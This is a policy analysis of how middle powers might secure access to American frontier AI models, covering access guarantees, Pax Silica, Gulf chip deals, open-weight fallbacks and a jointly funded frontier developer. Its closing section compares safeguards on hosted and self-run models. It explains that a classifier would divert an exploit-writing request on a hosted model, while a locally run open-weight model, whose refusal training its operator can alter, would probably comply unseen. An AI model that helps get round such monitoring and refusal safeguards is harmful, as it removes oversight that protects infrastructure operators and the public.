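A government that builds its own navigation satellites can use them for ten years or more, and their signals remain about as useful as those of GPS throughout. A national AI model starts falling behind the frontier within months of its release, so a government that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, would have to keep paying to rebuild its model.

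## Bargaining for guaranteed access

A government that doesn't want to keep rebuilding a national model could instead ask for a promise of continued access to American ones. That promise would have to come from the government that can order developers to disable their models. A developer can promise access in a contract, but contracts normally excuse a company from doing what the law forbids. Even if Anthropic had guaranteed uninterrupted service to every ministry in Europe, it would still have had to disable its two models in June 2026.

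### What a guarantee would have to say

A useful guarantee needs six terms, and a lawful order to stop the service would affect each of them differently.

| Term | What it promises | If the provider must obey an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Every model on general sale in the United States, including later versions | The order prevails, and the wording shows whether it broke the promise |
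| Notice period | Service for a fixed time after a decision to withdraw it | A company cannot wait if the order takes effect at once |
| Published grounds | A closed list of reasons for restricting access | A company can pass on only what officials tell it |
| Allied exemption | Vetted organisations in allied countries keep access whenever American ones do | It holds if officials write it into the order |
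| Transition rights | Time and help to move data and services elsewhere | They survive unless the order bans all dealings, as sanctions can |
| Remedy | Compensation, or the right to withdraw something given in return | A company may owe a refund, but only a government can offer more |

The guarantee should cover any model American customers can buy, from the day they can buy it, because a list of named models would be out of date within months. It would still exclude models on limited release, such as Mythos 5, unless it also reserved some early-access places for allied organisations.

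Advance notice lets a country install a replacement before the service stops. In the earlier example, a country that needed three months to switch lost 16 billion in a year without access. With three months' notice it would lose 8 billion, all of it because the replacement is weaker. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions recent statements that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after someone triggered a kill switch. It also quotes the strategist Ansgar Baums, who thinks American cloud companies might include such a buffer in a "customer reinsurance package".

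No company can promise such a buffer on its own, but the US government can grant one. It gave operators that rent chips to Chinese companies 90 days to comply, and companies that deal with the International Criminal Court about six months, but it gave Anthropic at most 90 minutes. An urgent security flaw can justify acting without notice, so a guarantee might permit an immediate suspension of up to two weeks and require notice for anything longer. The order of 12 June would at first have been within that limit. By 26 June, when officials let American organisations use Mythos 5 again, an exemption for allies would have obliged them to readmit vetted European organisations too.

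Publishing the grounds for restricting access would make it easier to tell a security restriction from coercion. Officials may need to keep their evidence secret, but they could show it to an ally's testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A list of grounds that includes "national security" without defining it could still allow coercion. Trade treaties usually let a country break their terms to protect its security, and the United States maintains that it alone can judge when its security requires this.

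Compensation would reduce the harm of a cut-off and therefore the leverage gained by threatening one. If the country that stood to lose 10.7 billion could count on 3 billion in compensation, the largest demand worth accepting would fall from 4.3 billion to 3.1 billion. But few governments would let a foreign tribunal fine them for a security decision. A more realistic remedy is the right to take back a concession, such as a promise to buy American chips.

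The legal form of a guarantee also affects how easily the US can withdraw it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while a president can abandon an agreement that a predecessor signed alone. BIS can amend its own regulations, and it can send a company an is-informed letter requiring a license for exports that those regulations otherwise allow. None of these forms makes a cut-off impossible, but a published regulation is harder to reverse quietly than a remark at a summit.

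### Talks over dinner, a declaration and a catalogue

Four days after the June order, G7 leaders were discussing something close to an exemption for allies. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that delegates raised it at the summit's opening dinner, mainly with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. The trusted partners could be countries or companies. An exemption for Italy could cover every Italian hospital, whereas if the list named companies, the Italian government would have to ask for places on it one at a time.

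Supporters argued that allies could use the models to strengthen their defences against China. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington and said that all countries should benefit from the technology. The talks ended without an agreement, and The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the scheme as "an idea floated over dinner".

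Foreign organisations have since had to rely on the companies' own programmes. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that Anthropic was continuing Project Glasswing, which it had planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still negotiating for access to Mythos.

The EU had meanwhile asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models during talks on Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. France at first opposed joining. According to Reiners, it relented after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. Guaranteed access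 was his main request, but he did not receive even an informal promise of it.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The declaration is political and has no legal force, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. Under a joint statement quoted by Euronews (2026), the EU is also to purchase "at least $40 billion" of American AI chips. The EU therefore has a purchasing target but no assurance that Washington will keep allowing the sales.

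Singapore's experience suggests that joining Pax Silica gives a country little protection. Singapore was among the first to sign, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Less than a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security included it in the November licence requirement for five countries. The bureau's fear of diversion to China may be justified, but signing gave Singapore no evident right to notice or an exemption.

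Washington may expect more loyalty from its partners than it offers them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had endorsed an American statement on AI. Reuters obtained the draft in August but could not establish whether anyone had sent it. The draft describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica, but Brookings points out that the wording could also apply to a project among allies that did not involve China.

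The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers packages of products rather than promises of access. Groups of companies assemble the packages, which cover chips and clouds, data, models, security and applications. The terms in the Federal Register (2026) exclude Chinese open-weight models and presume that at least 51% of the hardware's value will be American. A foreign "national champion" such as Mistral can lead on models or hardware only in exceptional cases, and only in its home country.

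Companies submitted 78 applications to the export programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). (The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) American diplomats will offer the groups' packages abroad, and the sellers will get faster export reviews and referrals for government finance. The programme was due to open on 30 November to companies that want help with a single deal.

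These benefits go to the sellers, but approval does not guarantee them an export licence, and the buyer gets no right to continued service. A ministry that bought all five layers would depend on one government for every one, and would have to arrange any Chinese fallback separately. GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, warns in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* that Washington could make restricted models available only to countries that buy the whole package. That would be coercion, but GPPi describes it only as a possibility and also thinks the programme may lack a clear purpose. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will approve deals the industry would have made anyway.

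### What the Gulf states obtained

The United Arab Emirates has won much better terms, partly by loosening its technology ties with China. In August 2023 the United States began to require licences to export Nvidia's best chips to parts of the Middle East. American officials were also pressing G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, over its links with Huawei. That December, G42's chief executive said the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese firms, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The United States could withhold chips and got much of what it wanted, although G42 was also paid well for agreeing.

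In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to stop chips being diverted, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

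Fourteen months later, BIS let the Emirati government and approved companies import AI chips without licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 among the approved companies, along with American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE became the first Arab country with A:5 export status. The Commerce Department cited the country's help in the war with Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, which most middle powers cannot match.

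Terms that depend on good relations with one administration may not outlast it. The new rule provides for favourable review of MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. A later administration could cite the investment as a reason to reopen the rule.

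The UAE's exemption covers chips but not models, so it would not protect Emirati users from another order like the one in June. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Qatar's deal has similar limits. The U.S. Department of Commerce has agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 23 November 2026). That is six times the number of H100s that the abandoned Biden caps would have allowed most countries through 2027. American companies will operate the data centres that receive two-thirds of the chips. Qatar must meet conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS will monitor. The announcement mentions no notice period or remedy if the approvals stop.

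| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What the United States has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | Talks, with no published agreement | Nothing |
| Pax Silica | Signed declaration, not legally binding | Cooperation on supply chains |
| Export packages | 33 groups of sellers approved | Possible help for the sellers |
| UAE chip access | Published regulation | Licence-free chips for approved users |
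| Qatar chip access | Deal announced | Licences for up to 300,000 chips |

### Washington's case against technology sovereignty

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues that governments are wrong to seek what he describes as a United Nations vision, in which every country would have its own computers, data and models. He writes that a company keeps the profits if it invents something new, but has to share a crowded market with a hundred rivals if it copies an existing product. If forty governments each pay for a national model, he argues, they will all end up with last year's technology in markets too small to support it.

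Helberg's example is 5G. The United States had no large manufacturer of 5G base stations, and it bought them from trusted allies instead of creating one. American companies made their money from the software and services that run over the network. He wants Pax Silica to work the same way, with one country supplying minerals, another computing power, and another talent.

The economic argument is sound, because national models built from scratch lag far behind and most countries would get more from using a good model than from owning a poor one. But as Reiners points out, Helberg does not discuss what happens when the supplier's government intervenes. A base station bought from Sweden would keep working for at least a while after a dispute with the Swedish government, whereas a provider can cut off access to a closed model the same day. The United States spent years urging allies to remove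 Huawei's 5G equipment because the Chinese government could give the company orders, and Europeans are now applying that reasoning to American companies.

Few of them want the complete separation Helberg attacks. A Commission text quoted by WITA, a Washington trade association, states that technological sovereignty "does not equate isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". ECFR's *Get over your X* recommends building "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud computing and AI for Europe to escape its dependence, and making strategic concessions if Washington retaliates. Meyers (2026), in *Europe's tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength*, comes closer to Helberg and would judge European policy by whether it produces technologies the rest of the world cannot do without.

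The remaining disagreement is about whether allies should protect themselves against the United States. Reiners thinks Washington could settle much of it by guaranteeing access, which would also help American companies compete with cheap Chinese models. He thinks Washington refuses because it wants to keep its allies loyal while remaining free to use its dominance. A more innocent reason is that officials may not want to promise anyone the next model when they cannot predict what it will do. An emergency clause in the guarantee would address most of that concern.

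### One patron, several suppliers or a common front

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the June order, treats alignment with one producer state as a reasonable choice for some countries. Its model is the UAE, "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Aligned countries get advanced technology quickly and avoid having to manage many suppliers, but they lose access to the rival's technology and have few options if their patron's priorities change. Chatham House therefore advises them to put the access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, in writing. The UAE and Qatar have at best partly done this for chips.

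Contracts with several suppliers suit countries with skilled buyers. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argues that coercion loses much of its value when users can switch easily between models. Ito is a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the AI company Sakana AI. He also wants governments to test models themselves, so they don't depend on foreigners to judge which replacement is good enough. If the US orders companies to restrict access, switching works only if at least one supplier is outside American control.

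In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends a different protection for each risk. Because a supplier may raise its prices or hold back its best version, he advises against systems that work with only one company's models. A supplier may also ration computing power when it wants the chips for its own training or for customers in its own country. Inference can't be stockpiled, so Leicht suggests buying it from data centres at home and in several places abroad, such as Norway and the Gulf. To protect against a complete cut-off, he recommends secure domestic computers for national security work, with contracts that let the best models run on them.

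Leicht does not think ordinary subscriptions provide reliable enough access. He argues that governments should negotiate framework agreements with the main developers, covering their own use and setting conditions for contracts with private companies. The closest example he gives is a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which has stalled. He calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June order was a much smaller use of the same power, and Anthropic's sales kept growing afterwards. Short restrictions may therefore do Washington less harm than his comparison implies.

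Joint bargaining is the least developed of the three approaches. In October 2026, according to Reiners, the EU and Canada were looking to band together to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. This intention gave neither of them any new right to American models. Brookings proposes a larger group including Europe, Japan and South Korea. Members would make binding promises to buy each other's AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where they care about who controls the system as well as what it costs. They would also share a stock of AI chips and ensure they could move their work between clouds.

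A large group of countries could negotiate a guarantee of access that includes a remedy if it is broken. The EU, for example, might make its target of $40 billion in chip purchases conditional on continued access to models. However, private companies would place most of those orders, and the Commission cannot easily tell them to stop. The EU has also ruled out trading away its rules for American technology companies, which might be the concession Washington would value most. A Commission spokesman told Axios in July that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests that countries could instead offer safety and security commitments in return for assured access, but it doubts that this would work for states with nothing else the United States wants.

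The three sets of advice conflict over how hard to push. Leicht wants middle powers to use their positions in the supply chain aggressively, and Chatham House would have them trade specialised products for long-term access. Brookings warns that using ASML's machines or Korean memory chips to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. A clause agreed in advance that linked the supply of machines to the supply of models would probably provoke less anger than a threat in the middle of a crisis. It would also have to survive American retaliation. Brookings expects Washington to impose licence conditions on chips or apply pressure through security ties in response to even a cautious coalition.

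They also disagree about where the money should go. Brookings estimates that its programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Leicht thinks middle powers should spend mainly on importing the best models, because waiting for a national developer to catch up can delay better decisions for years. Chatham House and Brookings both count on open-weight models to make switching easier. Leicht doubts that companies will keep giving away their strongest models, so he wants European allies to keep a developer such as Mistral in business as a shared fallback.

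## Running and building models at home

Even a written guarantee of access helps only while the other government honours it. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. A government can download an open-weight model and either run it unchanged or train it further on local data, or it can train a frontier model itself.

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for running and adapting models, and Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) estimates the cost of a frontier model that several countries would build together. Few published figures cover staffing and delay for the cheaper options, so the table's figures for these are approximate.

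| Hedge | Hardware | Staff | Cost | Delay | Foreign dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | For Kimi K3, at least 8 of the newest accelerators and preferably 64 or more | About ten operators, plus people to test models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Hours if the computers are ready, months if not | Chips, repairs and later versions |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Rented accelerators for days or weeks, then the same computers to run it | A small research team and local experts | Under $10 million per model | A few months | The original model and chips |
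| Train a frontier model | About 3 million accelerators | More than 3,000 | About $500 billion over four years | Two years or more | American chips and, at first, American coding tools |

### A fallback for essential services

A middle power might want a fallback for services it cannot suspend, such as emergency call handling, benefit payments and the defence of government networks. GOV.UK Chat would not need one, because people could search the website instead.

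Officials would start by testing several models on real cases from each service, and might choose different models for different jobs. For network defence, they might consider a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete programs for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Kimi K3 had failed at the hardest part of this work in July tests, but with Zhipu's model available, a security team that lost its American models now would probably lose less capability than those tests suggested.

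The licence also matters. Z.ai released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order against Anthropic. Lawfare notes that it came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the software. A government that saved a copy could keep using it on those terms even if Z.ai attached stricter ones to its next model.

Storing the weights is easy. Most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up four bits each. Its files total 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, and would fit on one ordinary disk. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawful copies, because a download site could withdraw a model. A ministry should also save the software that runs the model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of the open-source program vLLM, explains that when Moonshot released the model, vLLM could run it only from ready-made packages containing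 components that had not yet been formally released.

Finding enough computers is much harder. Eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators have at most 1.54 terabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the weights need, so vLLM's stated minimum is 16. Eight of the newer B300s have up to 2.3 terabytes, and the model barely fits. The model also needs memory for every conversation in progress, so a small system can serve only a few long requests at once.

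Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the model, recommends running it on 64 or more closely connected accelerators. Most of the model's parameters belong to 896 blocks called experts, and it uses 16 of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. All 896 have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Spreading the weights over 64 accelerators instead of eight reduces the memory they take up on each one from about 195 gigabytes to about 24, which leaves most of the memory free for conversations. Each expert can then also work on many people's requests together.

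The number of accelerators needed depends on how many answers the model must write at once. Suppose the essential services send 36,000 requests in their busiest hour, or ten a second, and each answer takes 20 seconds. About 200 answers (10 × 20) will then be in progress at any moment. If tests show that 64 accelerators can handle 250 at an acceptable speed, one cluster of that size is enough. Eight could run a convincing demonstration but still fail at peak demand. A second cluster of 64 at another site would keep the services running through a fire or power cut, bringing the total to 128.

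Leicht estimates that each accelerator, with its share of a data centre, costs up to about $100,000, so 128 would cost up to about $13 million. Keeping two operators on duty day and night takes about ten people. Woodward and Rogoyski's higher estimate is plausible for a country that wants to cover many more services. Renting the accelerators would be cheaper in a normal year, but most large cloud companies are American. If the US government cut off a popular model, thousands of other customers would also be trying to rent accelerators that day.

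Starting Kimi K3 takes little time once the computers are ready. The cloud company Hyperstack had it answering questions 11 minutes after starting the software. Copying the weights from storage first would take about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, or three and a half hours over a 1-gigabit one.

Adjusting the software around the model takes longer. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace one model in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A benefits office might have written its instructions for Claude, connected Claude to its databases and built checks that rely on Claude's answer format. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's answers may become highly unstable if it takes over a conversation that another model began, so staff would have to restart open cases.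 It also warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. The office would need to write and test tighter instructions in advance, because there would be no time to test them in an emergency.

The ministry could send a small share of its daily requests to the fallback and compare the answers with those of the main model. It could also turn off the main model for a day once or twice a year, because a fallback that nobody has used under full load may not work when it is needed.

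Updates can cause a similar problem, because a new open-weight model may be better overall but worse at one of the ministry's tasks. Operators should keep the old model until the new one passes the same tests. The new model may also be too big for the existing hardware. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, and Kimi K3 has almost three times as many. A successor with six trillion would need at least three terabytes for its weights alone and would not fit on eight B300s. A government that cannot buy more chips might have to stay with its old model.

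### Adapting a model to local needs

A general model may handle a country's language or laws poorly. Engineers can improve it through fine-tuning, or continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as court decisions or conversations in Swahili. This costs far less than training a new model because the original developer has already paid for most of the training.

CNAS tracks roughly 63 national model projects. Of these, 25 disclose which model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. Three-fifths of the foreign starting models are American. Chinese ones were largely absent before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a model that 01.AI has not published.

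Fine-tuning makes a model more useful but adds little to its owner's independence. A fine-tuned model is as hard to cut off as its base model and becomes outdated just as fast. When a better base model comes out, engineers have to repeat the fine-tuning. They can reuse the training examples, so a good national dataset may remain useful for several models. However, only 9% of the projects in the index involve data.

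Some governments train smaller models from scratch instead, partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. The index listed 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. These models are better suited to narrow jobs than to replacing Claude or ChatGPT.

### Why the best open-weight models come from China

Meta's Llama once led the open-weight field, but American developers now mostly sell exclusive access to their best models. In an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that if other countries gave away a model close to the frontier, American companies would have about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. Giving away their own models would undercut their sales in the same way, so they have a reason not to.

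Chinese developers have more to gain from publishing their models. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send customer data to a service in China but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. These companies also supply their own computers, which helps a developer that is short of chips.

Chinese policy encourages developers to give their models away. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses. The committee also accuses these developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train on them, which might help explain the quality of Chinese models but not their free release.

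Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could order developers to stop publishing new ones. According to the committee, it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. It has also been willing to block a foreign purchase of an AI company. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* reports that in January 2026 Chinese authorities blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese origins, on national security grounds. Woodward and Rogoyski add that attackers might use a Chinese model against Chinese interests, which could change Beijing's view of open releases. Developers might also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

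Beijing would gain little leverage by withholding the next version of a Chinese model from a country that uses American models every day and keeps the Chinese one in reserve. The country would lose nothing immediately, and having an outdated backup would matter only if Washington also cut off access to American models. Kazakhstan has more to lose because its main national model depends on a Chinese company's technology and support.

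### American moves against Chinese models

The US government could also make this fallback harder to use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the reaction in July 2026 to reports that it was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models. In a letter, 179 founders and companies asked officials to distinguish between a service operated by a foreign adversary and published weights that an American company runs itself. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it at first and were arguing the opposite in Washington. Both sell closed models and would gain customers if Chinese alternatives disappeared.

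*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) summarises an investigation of DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The Republican chairs of two House committees began the investigation in April and published the results on 20 November. Airbnb uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

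The chairs compare these models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies installed despite security warnings, and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is fair about the cost of replacing technology after companies have built around it, but less convincing about control. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for its adapted Qwen models and runs them on servers in the United States, so Alibaba cannot switch them off. Airbnb depends on Alibaba only for improvements. The chairs also worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, a risk that applies even if their developers never withhold anything.

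*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These are only proposals, and the ban would not directly bind a hospital in Lyon, but it could affect the hospital's American suppliers. A software company that removed Qwen from its product to keep its federal customers would probably not maintain another version for France. If American clouds stopped offering Chinese models, a government that planned to run its fallback there would lose that option, but a copy on its own computers would keep working.

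An American open-weight programme would help middle powers more than a ban would. Washington could not switch off the models either once middle powers had downloaded them, and governments that distrust Chinese models would no longer have to accept the longer lag of American open-weight models.

### What national programmes have running

Governments announce far more computing power than they have in operation. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that many national projects lack clear funding or technical expertise. The table compares the main announcements with systems already in operation. The operating systems listed are examples, because few governments publish a full count.

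| Programme | Money announced | Example of computing already running |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion target for public and private investment | JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030 | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| India | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 accelerators that private companies rent out at subsidised prices |
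| Japan | More than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 | ABCI 3.0 near Tokyo, with 6,128 Nvidia chips |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips |

The sums are hard to compare. Japan's includes chip factories, and the Emirati figure includes investments in other countries. CNAS warns that its totals combine early plans, signed contracts and money governments have already spent. Its entry for Abu Dhabi's Oracle-supplied cloud gives a budget of $3.54 billion. With 4,000 chips, that would be $885,000 per chip, roughly nine times what Leicht allows, so most of the money must be for something else. Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion through its state-backed company HUMAIN, which aims to build 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

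The EU's largest plan is for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 accelerators each. The European Commission first proposed four or five, and by November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was speaking of seven at a cost of about €30 billion. How much the gigafactories achieve may depend on permits and grid connections. In a financial model of data centres, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the time needed to get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime.

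India concentrates on making AI useful in its own languages. It has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and its government supports Sarvam, a developer whose models work in Indian languages. According to Chatham House, Britain's plan distinguishes between computers the government owns or can allocate, private computers in Britain, and computers it reaches through foreign partners. A private data centre in Britain may have an American owner, so the publicly controlled computers are the safest fallback.

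Every system in the table has far more than the 128 accelerators in the earlier example. Britain could run a fallback for essential services on a small part of Isambard-AI. But researchers already use the machine, so ministers would need the right to take over part of it in an emergency. Engineers would also need to have installed and tested the model beforehand. For this purpose, an agreement on emergency use of Isambard-AI may be more useful than another large computer.

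More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the index's April edition to 37% in August, and projects without one made up about half of those added since January. Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects fell to 45%, from 52% in the earlier edition as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment.

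These changes may partly reflect what governments choose to reveal. Some entries for planned data centres do not name a chip supplier, and the listed partners can omit a company that a project depends on. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for South Korea's A.X K1, but SK Telecom trained it on Nvidia chips. If Washington blocked chip sales to South Korea, the finished model would keep working, but SK Telecom would struggle to train a much larger one.

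### A shared frontier model for $500 billion

None of these programmes is on course to produce a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training one in late 2027 will cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, which several middle powers could afford. But that sum covers little more than training a single model. A developer also needs computers for the many experiments that come first and for the AI agents that now do much of its programming. Leicht includes these in his estimate for a new developer that several democracies would jointly own.

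| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia accelerators and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win public support, such as help with electricity bills | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Parts of existing companies such as Mistral | $25 billion |
| Rented computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
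| American coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht says his hardware figures could be far off, and at least one item looks too low. He allows about $3 billion for running costs such as electricity, but the data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts. At 5.5 gigawatts they would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, costing nearly $4 billion at $80 a megawatt-hour. Several years at that rate would add only a few per cent to the total. Delay would add more. Leicht told Reed in June that the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months governments waited. By that rule, it is now about $600 billion.

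The amount is large but not impossible for a group of rich countries. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to estimates that Brookings cites. But those companies need computers to serve billions of users, while the shared developer would at first need them mainly for research. Leicht thinks the developer could release a frontier model about two years after starting if all went well, and that governments would probably have to subsidise it afterwards.

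He would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia and leave places for Britain, Japan and South Korea, which he thinks are too dependent on American protection to be reliable members now. A small group of leading researchers would run the developer like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it, but ministers would have no part in technical decisions. Members would hand over most of their funding and other resources at the start and could not take them back. This would make it harder for Washington to tempt a member away with cheap chips or a special access deal, but it would also require parliaments to give up control of very large sums for a project that might fail.

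The plan's greatest weakness is that it relies on American hardware to escape American control. The EU's seven gigafactories would have about 700,000 accelerators in total at their planned size, less than a quarter of what Leicht says the project needs. If deliveries were spread evenly over four years and Washington stopped them after the first year, the developer would keep 750,000 working chips but could not buy the rest. American developers could also refuse to supply coding agents, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models to build rival ones.

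Leicht's answer is to threaten to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and wants more customers, would then lobby the US government to let the sales continue. This might work while American officials doubted the project would succeed, but they would have more reason to stop it once it began to catch up. By then, its members would have spent much of the money.

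Leicht expects governments to refuse. He would like them to use ordinary economic policy, if it is enough, to encourage developers that stay a few months behind, because these developers slightly weaken American leverage and give secure access for uses that do not need frontier models. But he does not accept them as a substitute for the shared project. He argues that if Washington withholds the most powerful models, a weaker one will not protect anybody, and if it keeps selling them, countries would do better to import them. However, access can also fail for a few weeks or for only some models, as it did in June, and a country with a slightly weaker model of its own would then lose much less. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes about an eighth as much. This makes it fairly cheap to build models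 that trail the frontier, though not to catch up.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that the same countries first combine their positions in the chip supply chain and use them to bargain for access to American models. As guywj accepts, Washington could try to split this coalition too. But its members would find out whether they could stay together before they had to raise $500 billion.

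## How hedging affects safeguards on deployed models

A developer that can cut off foreign access to a model can also withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June only because no customer had a copy. A government that runs an open-weight model at home avoids foreign cut-offs, but it gives up having a developer that can monitor, repair and withdraw the model. The government can replace some of those safeguards with its own.

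### One request, two models

Suppose an engineer at a Polish electricity company finds a flaw in the software that controls the company's substations and wants to know how serious it is. She asks a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and run it on a test system. An attacker who had stolen the code could make an identical request.

If she uses Fable 5, a classifier will probably detect the request and pass it to an older, weaker model. If she instead uses an open-weight model on the company's own computers, it will probably do the work, and only the company will know. The table shows who holds each power.

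| Safeguard | Closed model on a hosted service | Open-weight model on the company's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Developer, through training and classifiers | Developer, through training, though the company can change this or add a filter |
| Monitoring use | Developer or cloud company | The company, for its own staff only |
| Suspending accounts | Developer or cloud company | The company, for its own staff only |
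| Security updates | Developer, for all customers at once | The company, if someone publishes an update |
| Outside inspection | Testers the developer admits | Anyone with the weights and enough computers |
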